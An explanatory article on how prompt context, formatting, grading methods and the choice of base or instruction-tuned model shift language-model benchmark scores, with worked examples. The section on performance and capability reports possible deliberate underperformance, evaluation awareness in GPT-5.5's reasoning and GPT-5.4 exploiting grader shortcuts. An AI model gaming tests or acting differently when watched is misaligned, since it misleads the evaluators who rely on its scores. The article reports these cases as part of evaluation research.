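# How Prompt Context and the Choice of Base or Instruction-Tuned Model Change Capability Measurements

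## What an evaluation run measures

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. For a language model, the test is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The result is a number, most often the percentage of answers marked correct. Researchers use these numbers to compare models, and developers and regulators draw on them when they decide whether a system is fit for release. However, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

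An evaluation score depends on the text around the question as well as on the model. Qwen2.5-Math, a model for mathematics, scores between 0.0 and 38.2 as that text changes, even though its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) stay the same. Most models also exist in several versions, from the raw product of pretraining to an assistant that follows instructions, and these respond differently to the same text. Before a score means much, an evaluator therefore has to settle how far context changes it and which version of the model to test.

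### One question, from prompt to mark

This invented question is in the style of a school science test: "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?" The options are oxygen, nitrogen, helium and carbon dioxide.

A multiple-choice item in a dataset is only a question and a list of choices. The evaluator decides how to turn it into a prompt, and can list the choices with letters or leave them out. She can put a few solved examples before the question (few-shot) or none (zero-shot). She can also ask for a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes out before its answer. Chat models add a system prompt, which holds instructions placed before the user's first message, and a chat template, the fixed markers and role labels that wrap the conversation. Prompt context is everything the model reads besides the question itself. A model's prompt sensitivity is how much its score changes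 when the prompt changes but the task does not.

A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which may be single characters, pieces of words or whole words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. This step can distort a measurement. Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a guide from an evaluation team at Hugging Face, explains that some tokenizers would merge the end of the prompt and the start of the answer into a single token. If an evaluator tokenizes the two parts separately and joins them, the model receives a sequence that it rarely met in training, and its probabilities become less reliable. To avoid this, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, their widely used testing library, lm-eval, moves trailing spaces from the prompt into the answer. *TokEval* (2026), a suite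 for comparing tokenizers, instead drops the affected tokens from the end of the prompt and forces the model to produce those characters again.

A language model's only output is the probability that each token in its vocabulary follows the input sequence, written P(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁). An evaluator can get an answer from these probabilities in two ways.

One is generation, in which the software picks a token, appends it to the prompt, and runs the model again, repeating until it reaches a stop marker or a length limit. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same question can give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are chosen.

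The other way is log-probability scoring, in which the model writes nothing. The evaluator attaches each candidate answer *y* to the prompt *x*, looks up the probability that the model gave to each token of the candidate, and adds the logarithms:

log P(y | x) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₀, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The evaluation treats the candidate with the highest total log probability as the model's answer. Suppose the model gives "carbon" a probability of 0.40 as the next token and then "dioxide" a probability of 0.95. The total for carbon dioxide is log 0.40 + log 0.95, or about −0.97. If "oxygen" is a single token with probability 0.30, its total is about −1.20, so carbon dioxide is the answer. Open Evals points out that this procedure can favour a model that would have written something else if it had generated its answer freely. The procedure is also often unavailable, because many commercial interfaces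 do not return the probabilities.

The last part of an evaluation run is the grader, the rule, program or model that decides whether an output counts as correct. Grading is simple with log-probability scoring but harder with generated text. A grader that accepts only the exact string "carbon dioxide" will fail a model that wrote "CO₂". Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. The same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Multiple-choice questions avoid the difficulty by limiting the possible answers, and code benchmarks avoid it by running the code. Human markers can judge free text, but they are slow and costly, and they also make errors.

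### Why a base model continues and a tuned model answers

Every language model goes through these steps. What it does with the prompt depends on its training.

Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and a model with only this training is called a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that base models treat instructions as text to complete rather than commands to execute. Given only the photosynthesis question, a base model might answer it, but it might just as plausibly write a second question about plants, because exam questions often follow one another. This is why few-shot prompts became the standard way to test base models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the old method as showing the model several worked examples, then an unfinished phrase. When a new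 question follows a few answered ones, the most likely continuation is another answer.

Post-training covers all training after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from demonstrations of instructions and good responses. Preference training comes next. In one common form, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that a separate reward model scores highly. Another form, direct preference optimization, adjusts the weights using pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. Both make the kinds of answers people prefer much more probable. The resulting instruction-tuned model still predicts one token after another, but once the template has marked the end of the user's message, a response to that message is by far the most likely continuation. A prompt without the template lacks part of what the training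 relied on.

A reasoning model receives further training, typically reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and learns to write a long chain of thought before answering. For testing these models, Open Evals advises removing the thinking text before grading and allowing far more tokens than an ordinary chat model needs.

Comparing a model's base and reasoning versions cleanly is hard when the prompt context changes along with the weights. For example, Sebastian Raschka's teaching code loads either version of Qwen3 0.6B, a small model. The base version gets a plain tokenizer, while the reasoning version gets a chat template, a cue for the assistant's turn, and a switch that turns thinking on.

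Post-training can also damage abilities the model already had. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which openly describes a model's training recipe, reports that reinforcement learning on one unfiltered set of conversation prompts noticeably degraded other abilities, most visibly coding. A low score from a tuned model may therefore reflect either a poor prompt or real damage from training.

### The five inputs to a score

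The whole run can be written as a function:

score = S(M, C, D, Q, G) = (1/n) Σᵢ G(qᵢ, yᵢ)

Here *qᵢ* is one of *n* questions, and *yᵢ* is the model's output for that question in its context. The grader returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Input | What it covers in the photosynthesis example |
|---|---|
| M, model version | The base model, or an instruction-tuned or reasoning version made from it |
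| C, prompt context | System prompt, template, lettered choices, solved examples |
| D, decoding settings | Greedy or sampled, temperature, token limit, stop markers |
| Q, question set | Which benchmark, which edition, all of it or a part |
| G, grader | Exact match, a checking program, a model acting as judge |

Under log-probability scoring, D is nearly empty because the model writes nothing and G only compares totals. By contrast, when an AI agent works through a task over many steps, the harness (the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic) rebuilds the context before each step and sets the budget, so it affects both C and D. The five inputs are also not quite exhaustive. Open Evals lists the graphics hardware, inference library, batch size and numerical precision as things that can change results even when the code is identical.

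A published score usually takes the form "model X gets 84 percent on benchmark Y". This gives M and Q, but the other three inputs may be in an appendix or not reported at all. Biderman and colleagues complain that most papers document such details insufficiently. From the pattern of scores, they inferred that the developers of the Mistral and Llama models had used a prompt with lettered choices on ARC, a set of school science questions. They could not find this documented in any technical report, so anyone trying to reproduce the published figure would have had to guess the format. The developers' choice was reasonable, but it affects the score. When Biderman and colleagues ran a zero-shot test on the harder part of ARC, Mistral 7B scored 22 points higher with lettered choices in the prompt than with no choices.

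Fuller reporting of evaluation settings takes very little space. In a single sentence, *TokEval* reports that its test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, used a specific version of the testing library, eight solved examples with chain of thought, exact-match grading, and all 1,319 problems. For the programming benchmark HumanEval, it reports greedy decoding and no examples. Raschka recommends recording the complete generation configuration, including the random seed and the stop conditions.

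### Performance and capability

Even a fully documented score describes one run. Most people who read it want to know something else, namely what the model can do.

Since Noam Chomsky's work on language in the 1960s, cognitive scientists have distinguished competence, a person's underlying knowledge, from performance, what the person does with it on some occasion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) applies this distinction to AI using a definition from philosophy, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Trying is an odd notion for a language model, so a workable substitute is that the model succeeds reliably over a suitable range of questions, under suitable conditions. Prompts that supply the answer have to be ruled out. For example, a model told to reply "carbon dioxide" to everything will correctly answer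 a photosynthesis question with that answer, but this is no evidence that it knows any biology.

Performance can overstate or understate capability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and a well-prepared student who fails because of anxiety. It argues that researchers who study language models almost always guard against the first kind of error but overlook the second.

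Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model from 2022, on the easier part of ARC. It scored 72.4 percent when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts, but 26.5 percent with lettered choices, about what guessing among four options would give. The model's completions showed that it was failing to follow the lettered format. Biderman and colleagues remark that if this had been the only format in use, the field might have concluded that the model's training data were worthless. The model's trouble with lettered choices is little evidence about current systems, but anyone who tests with only one prompt can still mistake a failure to follow the format for a lack of capability.

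Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and under-elicitation means falling short of that. Elicitation depends as much on the computing budget as on the wording of the prompt. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the best score was only a lower bound on what the model could do.

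A model might also deliberately underperform. Models may behave differently when they show evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognise, or appear to recognise, that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead to the model losing abilities or not being deployed. The model still answered correctly. However, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52 percent of the samples, compared with none in the comparison condition, which makes its correct answers harder to interpret.

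An evaluation can also overstate a model's capability. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, or the model may find a way to satisfy the grader without doing the task. METR, another independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a human about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of its successful runs. OpenAI reports that without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

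Genuine success can mislead too, if the test covers only a narrow range. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on a family of ordering problems whose difficulty the researchers could keep raising. Strong models did reasonably well within a bounded range but failed the paper's criterion for competence across the family. On this view, a better score may only mean that a model succeeds over a wider range. The criterion is demanding, and few people would meet it for long mental arithmetic, but it shows how much a fixed test set leaves untested.

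An average also doesn't show whether a model has lost an ability or become erratic. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical model that attempts ten tasks four times each. If it solves six tasks on every attempt and the other four never, it has 24 successes out of 40. It can also reach 24 by solving nine tasks two or three times each. Its average is 60 percent in both cases, although it can solve three more tasks when it is erratic.

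*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes treating the probabilities a model assigns to strings as the natural measure of its competence, and its prompted answers as performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a base model that cannot reply in the format of a test about other people's false beliefs may still assign the right completion a higher probability than the wrong ones. These probabilities are useful evidence of capability, but they also depend on the prompt and on the candidates the evaluator chose to compare, as GPT-NeoX's two scores show.

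The choice between a base and an instruction-tuned model also affects what an evaluation measures. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compared base and chat versions of the same models, using both prompted answers and measurements taken inside the network. Instruction tuning improved the answers but barely changed the internal measure of linguistic competence. If this held for abilities in general, evaluators could treat tuning as a way to improve access to what the model had already learned in pretraining. However, the experiment covered grammar and word concepts in models that are now old, and training damaged *Rufus-Air*'s coding ability, which is a reason not to assume the same for other abilities.

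## Wording and formatting of the question

Listing lettered choices, as in the test of GPT-NeoX-20B, gives a model information it would otherwise lack. A model may also answer differently after changes that add no information and would not affect a person's answers, such as replacing a colon with a dash, numbering the options instead of lettering them, or writing "select" instead of "choose".

### What counts as the same question

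Here is the photosynthesis question in a common layout:

```
Choose the correct answer.
Question: Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
A. oxygen
B. nitrogen
C. helium
D. carbon dioxide
Answer:
```

And here is a second version:

```
Select the option that answers the question.
QUESTION - Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
(1) carbon dioxide; (2) oxygen; (3) helium; (4) nitrogen
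ANSWER -
```

The second version has a different instruction, capital letters in the field names, and dashes instead of colons. The options have numbers instead of letters, share one line, and come in a different order. The correct answer is still carbon dioxide, but a model that answers with a label must give 1 instead of D.

Researchers call these changes to wording and formatting meaning-preserving, but some are more likely to alter the meaning than others. Changes to punctuation, spacing and capital letters are the least likely to do so. Reordering the options is usually safe too, unless one of them refers to others by label, as in "both A and B". Paraphrased instructions need checking, and rewording the question itself is riskier. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to replace words in test questions with synonyms and told it to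 preserve technical terms. In one of the paper's examples, about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the first phrase is the name of Maslow's theory, so someone who had learned the theory could reasonably hesitate over the second.

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 12,000 instructions in ten ways. They described their rewriting strategies as semantically equivalent, but some rewrites added ambiguity and others added a lot of unrelated background. Instructions with higher average scores across the versions also varied less between versions. This is partly arithmetic, because a single bad version both lowers the average and increases the variation. A different response may also be correct when a rewrite makes the request vaguer.

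### Punctuation, spacing and labels

The best-known measurements of format sensitivity come from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) and used models that are now old. The researchers tested only formatting changes that should not alter a prompt's meaning. They wrote a small grammar in which each field of a prompt has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar also covers the spacing between fields and the labels of listed options. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, ignoring capitalization. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, Sclar and colleagues drew ten equivalent formats at random and kept the solved examples and their order fixed, so that only the format varied.

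Their measure was the spread, which is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst:

spread = maxₚ accuracy(p) − minₚ accuracy(p)

The headline figure of 76 points is the largest spread the researchers report for LLaMA-2-13B, and it is an extreme case. The median spread, across the models and the numbers of solved examples, was 7.5 points. Both figures depend on how many formats the researchers tried, since a spread can't shrink as formats are added. They estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least 5 points in about 17 percent of tasks.

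Sometimes a single edit changed accuracy substantially. In one task, the model had to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised its accuracy from 4.3 percent to 82.6 percent. Random guessing would be expected to score about 25 percent, so the lower score suggests that the colons pushed the model towards particular wrong labels.

Most edits changed accuracy much less. The share of single edits that changed it by 5 points or more was 24 percent when the grader checked whether the output began with the right answer, but only 11 percent when it compared the probabilities of the valid options. Some of the sensitivity therefore depends on the grading method, and some researchers argue that much of it does.

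Good formats were also hard to predict. Sclar and colleagues built chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did in about a third of the chains, the same proportion expected if the three scores were in random order. An evaluator therefore can't expect to find the best format by making one small improvement after another.

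### Paraphrased instructions

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, studied wording rather than punctuation. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions, and human annotators removed the faulty ones, 10 percent for one benchmark and about 16 percent for another. The study covered 39 tasks and 6.5 million test instances. It tested 16 open instruction-tuned models, plus four OpenAI models in a smaller side test.

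Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure how closely the rankings of models agreed across different instructions. W is 1 if the rankings are identical and approaches 0 as they become unrelated. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple word tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder tasks. Agreement may have been higher on the harder tasks partly because their prompts included an example of the expected answer format, so fewer models would have lost marks for presentation. Even so, on one of the harder tasks the model T0pp came first under one instruction and ninth under another.

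Changing one word could also help one model and hurt another in the same family. When "lacks" replaced "excludes" in the instruction, Flan-T5-Large lost 28 points on average, while the larger Flan-T5-XL gained 46.

### Shared shifts and interactions

Nobody could describe that edit as making the test easier or harder, because its effect depended on the model. This distinction determines whether a comparison between models survives a change of prompt, and a simple equation makes it precise:

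s(m, p) = μ + aₘ + bₚ + cₘₚ + noise

Here *s* is the score of model *m* under prompt *p*, and μ is the average over all models and prompts. The term *aₘ* is how far the model's own average lies above or below μ, and *bₚ* is the shift that all models share under that prompt. The interaction *cₘₚ* is the extra gain or loss for one model under one prompt.

Suppose an evaluator tests two models with three prompts. The table gives invented scores for model A and two possible sets of scores for model B.

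| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| Model B, with a shared shift | 76 | 66 | 71 | 71 |
| Model B, with an interaction | 66 | 76 | 71 | 71 |

With a shared shift, prompt 1 raises both models' scores by 5 points and prompt 2 lowers them by 5, so A leads by 4 points under every prompt and the interaction terms are all zero. With an interaction, A leads by 14 points under prompt 1, trails by 6 under prompt 2 and leads by 4 under prompt 3. The mean of the two models' scores is 73 under every prompt, so there is no shared shift. The 5-point effects are in the interaction terms instead, with opposite signs for the two models.

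Model B has the same average and the same 10-point spread in both rows. If a study reports only how much each model's score varies, readers therefore cannot tell whether a different wording or format would change the ranking of the models.

An interaction does not always change the models' ranking. If A scored 10 points higher in every case, it would lead by 24, 4 and 14 points. The risk of a changed ranking is greatest for models with similar scores, which are often the ones people most want to compare. A shift that affects all models equally can also matter, for example when a developer has promised extra safeguards above a fixed score, or when someone compares a new result with a published one from a different prompt.

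Sclar and colleagues found that changing the prompt format can reverse which of two models scores higher. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points under one format, the lower-scoring model led by at least 2 points under another format with a probability of 14 percent. In 76 percent of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation for most of them.

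Chance explains some changes in rank. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and ranked 20 prompts on several random samples of questions. With 200 questions per sample from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, each of five samples gave a different best prompt for Mistral-7B. Rankings for Phi-3-mini, another small model, were much steadier on GSM8K, with an average correlation of 0.91 between samples. However, only 20 percent of the pairs of samples agreed on the best prompt, because the leading prompts, unlike the weak ones, were too close to separate.

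Du and colleagues ranked prompts rather than models, but the same noise affects rankings of models with similar scores. Mizrahi and colleagues used 100 questions for each instruction, so some of the disagreement in their rankings is probably due to chance as well.

### What later studies add

Kostić and colleagues ran 23 models on MMLU, SQuAD (which asks for an answer from a given passage), and AMEGA (which has open-ended clinical questions). They used each benchmark in its original form and in two altered forms, one that replaced words with synonyms and one that changed the grammar, for example from active to passive voice.

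On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and grammatical changes lowered it by 1.6. The drop was almost entirely shared across models, and their ranking barely changed. Kendall's τ between the original and new rankings, where 1 means identical order, was 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for grammatical changes. The same pattern would appear if the rewriting had spoiled some questions for every model, as it may have done with Maslow's theory, so the 7.7-point drop is not a clean measure of sensitivity to wording.

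The grammatical changes to SQuAD lowered scores less, by 2.7 points on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, but changed the ranking of models more. Kendall's τ fell to 0.87, and GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th place to 9th. The average drop on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to whether its ranking will stay the same.

These studies mostly change one aspect of the prompt at a time. *DOVE*, by Habba, Arviv and colleagues, varied five together, using six sets of option labels, seven separators between options, six orders of the options, 13 wordings of the instruction, and prompts with or without solved examples. The combinations give 6,552 versions of each of 7,800 questions from 78 datasets. The models had at most 8 billion parameters.

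In the most extreme result, OLMo, an open model, scored from 1 to 99 percent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. One of the six answer orders put the correct option first. A model that favoured the first option would do very well with that order and badly with the others, regardless of its knowledge of the subject. The range may therefore reflect position bias more than a general sensitivity to prompts.

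Accuracy varied less when averaged over the other dimensions. Changing the instruction alone moved Mistral's accuracy by 8 points. OLMo did best with Greek letters as option labels, while Mistral did better with two other sets. For some questions, a model failed under every version of the prompt, which is much better evidence that it cannot answer them than a single failure would be.

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four families on factual questions and on questions about political opinions and values. Consistency, the share of prompt versions on which a model gave its most common answer, averaged 0.85 for factual questions and 0.79 for opinion questions. The gap almost closed when only synonyms changed (0.94 and 0.93) but widened when the layout changed (0.87 and 0.74). A model's reply to one political question is therefore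 weak evidence that it has a stable view.

In Kamal and colleagues' data, changing the order of the options had by far the largest effect, lowering consistency to 0.49 for facts and 0.33 for opinions. This effect may be overstated, because they describe converting substitute labels back to the original letters before comparing answers but describe no similar conversion for shuffled options. If they compared letters alone, a model that chose carbon dioxide every time would look inconsistent whenever carbon dioxide moved to a different letter. They also found a strong statistical interaction between the model and the kind of change, but the option-order results contribute to it.

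Even for a single model, there may be no wording that is best for every question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis, examined which template worked best on each question for four models after further fine-tuning. On average, a fixed ranking of templates did not explain 54 percent of the variation on individual questions. This share was only 15 percent on HellaSwag, where a few templates worked badly on nearly every question, but more than 70 percent on some other tasks. Two prompts can therefore produce the same average score while the model gets different questions right.

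### Why small changes matter

One proposed cause is the tokenizer. A typing error can make it split a familiar word into several unfamiliar pieces, and an extra space can change where one token ends and the next begins. The model then receives a different sequence of numbers, even though a reader would hardly notice the change in the text.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) tested how much edits to a prompt changed a model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the network. Typing errors changed it most, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then synonyms. Edits that shifted tokens out of line with the original prompt also changed it more than swapping a token for a synonym. These results fit the tokenizer explanation but do not isolate it, because a typing error changes the spelling as well as the token boundaries.

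Another proposed cause is that models do better with formats that were common in their training text. The evidence is indirect. Mizrahi and colleagues tested OpenAI models and found that the benchmark's original instructions beat the average paraphrase in 72.5 percent of cases, but the original instructions may simply have been clearer. They also cite earlier work in which models did better on instructions from their training than on new paraphrases. When they tried paraphrases that people had written after the models were trained, the rankings still changed, so exposure to particular wordings cannot be the whole explanation.

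A direct test would count how often each format appears in the training data, or vary that frequency and retrain. None of these studies counted formats. Sadrieh came closer to the retraining test by fine-tuning models on several phrasings of each task instead of one. This raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation on individual questions.

Sadrieh then examined the fine-tuning. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, different phrasings of the same example pushed 57 percent of the weights in conflicting directions. A training method that resolved these conflicts roughly halved the variation on individual questions in the two smaller models. This intervention is better evidence that the conflicts cause the variation than a correlation would be. The method did not work as well in the two larger models, where Sadrieh trained small add-on components instead of adjusting all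 the weights.

Liu and Chu offer a more general mathematical account. They treat the model as a function that takes a hidden state *h* and returns the log probability of the correct next token, *y*. Suppose two prompts with the same meaning produce the states *h₀* and *h₁*. If the states are close, a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line near one point, gives

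log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient, ∇log π, measures how quickly the log probability changes as the numbers in the state change. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors can't be larger than the product of their lengths. This puts a ceiling on the approximate difference between the prompts:

|Δ log π| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Liu and Chu found that in Llama 3.2 3B, the second length, the distance between the states of prompts with the same meaning, grew from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. This raised the ceiling, even though the gradient shrank. By contrast, an image classifier they trained drew pictures of the same class together over most of its depth.

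This argument has gaps. A high upper bound on the difference in probability does not show that the difference is large. The straight-line approximation is reliable only when the states are close, and a distance of 70 may not be close enough. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length one. That limits any distance between them to 2, so the distances in the language model must be on a different scale.

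They did run one causal test, in which forcing the distance between hidden states to zero at a chosen layer reduced prompt sensitivity. This confirms that the difference in hidden states mediates the effect, but the result is unsurprising, since making the states equal should make the outputs more alike. Why training leaves equivalent prompts so far apart is still unexplained. All the models they analysed had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

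### Newer and larger models

Among the older models, even large ones were sensitive to the wording and formatting of a question. Sclar and colleagues tried 320 formats on LLaMA-2-70B and found a median spread of 17 points. The median for GPT-3.5 was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. The two medians are not directly comparable, because the researchers scored the models differently and ran the Llama model at reduced numerical precision. Sadrieh also cites work on the Llama-2 chat models in which variation between prompts rose slightly from the 7-billion-parameter version to the 70-billion-parameter version.

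In newer results, the effect of model size depends on the task. Kostić and colleagues found that when the wording changed, larger models' scores fell less on SQuAD and AMEGA but more on MMLU, where the correlation between model size and the drop in score was 0.84. They take the MMLU result as a sign that larger models can be more fragile. A simpler explanation is that the smallest models scored too low to fall much further. Gemma 3 270M started at 13.3 percent, well below chance, and its accuracy hardly changed. Among models that could do the test, size made little difference. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 lost 9.7 points, and the 235-billion-parameter version lost 9.4.

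The larger models Sadrieh tested varied less than half as much on individual questions as the smaller ones. But they also had a different kind of fine-tuning, so size may not be the reason.

Newer models show no clear improvement either. In the tests by Kostić and colleagues, replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU scores by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 8.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, about the same as for Llama 3.3 70B. Some of that drop probably comes from synonyms that spoiled the question, which would lower even a perfectly robust model's score. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are also smaller or faster models from 2025, so the results don't show how sensitive the strongest models of 2026 are.

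## How answers are read and scored

Sclar and colleagues found that a single formatting edit changed accuracy by 5 points or more about twice as often under one grading method as under another. When a score changes with the prompt, the model may have given a different answer, or the grader may have failed to recognize the same answer in a different form.

### Three ways to score one question

Suppose an evaluator tests a small hypothetical model on the photosynthesis question. She could list the options with the letters A to D, end the prompt with "Answer:", and look up the probability of each letter as the next token. The model gives A 0.31, B 0.21, C 0.19 and D 0.25. A has the highest probability, so the model's answer is oxygen, which is wrong.

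She could instead prompt the model with only the question and "Answer:", leaving out the options, and compare the log probabilities of the full answer texts. If these are −0.97 for carbon dioxide and −1.20 for oxygen, as in the earlier calculation, and the other two options score lower, the model's answer is carbon dioxide, which is correct. Researchers call this the cloze format, after the exercise of filling in a missing word.

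An evaluator can list the answer options and let the model write a reply. If the model writes "Plants take in carbon dioxide," an automatic grader that searches for "the answer is" followed by a letter will find no match and mark the reply wrong, even though a person would mark it correct.

The same model passed once and failed twice. It failed when answering with a letter because it did not connect the right answer to its label, and it failed when writing out a reply because the grader did not recognize its correct answer.

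Changing the scoring method often also changes the prompt. In the cloze format, the prompt leaves out the answer options, so the model cannot compare them. This format cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above", as Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) point out in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing base models.

### Correcting for the length of an answer

Scoring full answer texts also tends to favor shorter answers, because every token has a probability below 1 and so adds a negative logarithm to the total. Biderman and colleagues warn that the comparison may often default to the shortest option.

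Suppose a weaker model gives "carbon" a probability of 0.20, then "dioxide" 0.90, and gives "oxygen" 0.30. The total for carbon dioxide is −1.71 and the total for oxygen is −1.20, so oxygen wins. Evaluators use the raw total or one of three corrections, where *y* is the answer and *x* is the prompt:

raw total = log P(y | x)

per token = log P(y | x) / number of tokens in y

per character = log P(y | x) / number of characters in y

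mutual information = log P(y | x) − log P(y | "Answer:")

The mutual-information score measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer, compared with a prompt that contains only "Answer:". This keeps a word from scoring highest just because it is common. For example, if the model gives carbon dioxide a probability of 0.0001 and oxygen 0.0005 without the question, oxygen must be five times as probable as carbon dioxide with the question to get the same score.

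| Score | Carbon dioxide | Oxygen | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw total | −1.71 | −1.20 | Oxygen |
| Per token | −0.86 | −1.20 | Carbon dioxide |
| Per character | −0.12 | −0.20 | Carbon dioxide |
| Mutual information | 7.50 | 6.40 | Carbon dioxide |

The per-token score depends on the tokenizer. If another model's tokenizer split "oxygen" into two tokens with the same combined probability, its average would be −0.60 and "oxygen" would again score highest. As *Beyond Metrics* (2024) explains, two models can give every string the same probability and still get different per-token scores. Dividing by the number of characters or bytes avoids this.

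Dividing an answer's score by any measure of its length can also overcorrect, because easily predicted tokens raise a long answer's average whether or not the answer is correct. For example, "dioxide" is easy to predict after "carbon".

Gu and colleagues compared all four scoring formulas on ten benchmarks with 15 base models and found that none was best overall. On HellaSwag, dividing by the number of characters was best for all 15 models, while on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, mutual information was best for all 15. Their standard therefore fixes one formula for each benchmark. This lowered accuracy only slightly compared with choosing the best formula for each model, which could have meant scoring models differently on the same benchmark.

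### The dispute over LLaMA's MMLU score

In 2023, these details led to a public argument when LLaMA-65B's MMLU score on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models, was much lower than the figure in the LLaMA paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the use of different programs to run the same benchmark.

The original MMLU code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford, had the model generate an answer and counted it as correct if it was the right letter. If the most probable token was an unrelated word, the model failed the question under HELM, but it could still pass under the original code by ranking the right letter above the other three. The version of lm-eval behind the leaderboard listed the options in the prompt and compared the probabilities of whole answers,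 each made up of the letter and its text.

| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon-40B scored 3.9 points higher than LLaMA-65B under lm-eval, the program the leaderboard had used, but 7.8 points lower under the original code. Of the three programs, only lm-eval ranked Falcon first.

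The 15-point gap for LLaMA-65B can't be attributed to the scoring method alone, because the lm-eval prompt also left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a thread on the leaderboard's forum, a user blamed a tokenization fault in lm-eval and expected a later version to raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average.

The library's contributors rewrote its MMLU test to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models. This fixed the leaderboard's figures, but a year later Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reported that developers still used non-standard prompts for the MMLU scores they published, which made the scores hard to compare.

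### Which models can use the letters

The weakest models in the table did better when the program scored whole answers. Falcon-7B and GPT-NeoX-20B scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing with the letters alone, but 33 to 35 percent on whole answers. To answer with a letter, a model must work out which option is right and then take the extra step of connecting it to a label, which small base models often fail to do. Continuing a question with the answer itself is closer to the next-token prediction they were trained on. According to Gu and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers adopted the cloze format for GPT-3 because the model did much better with it.

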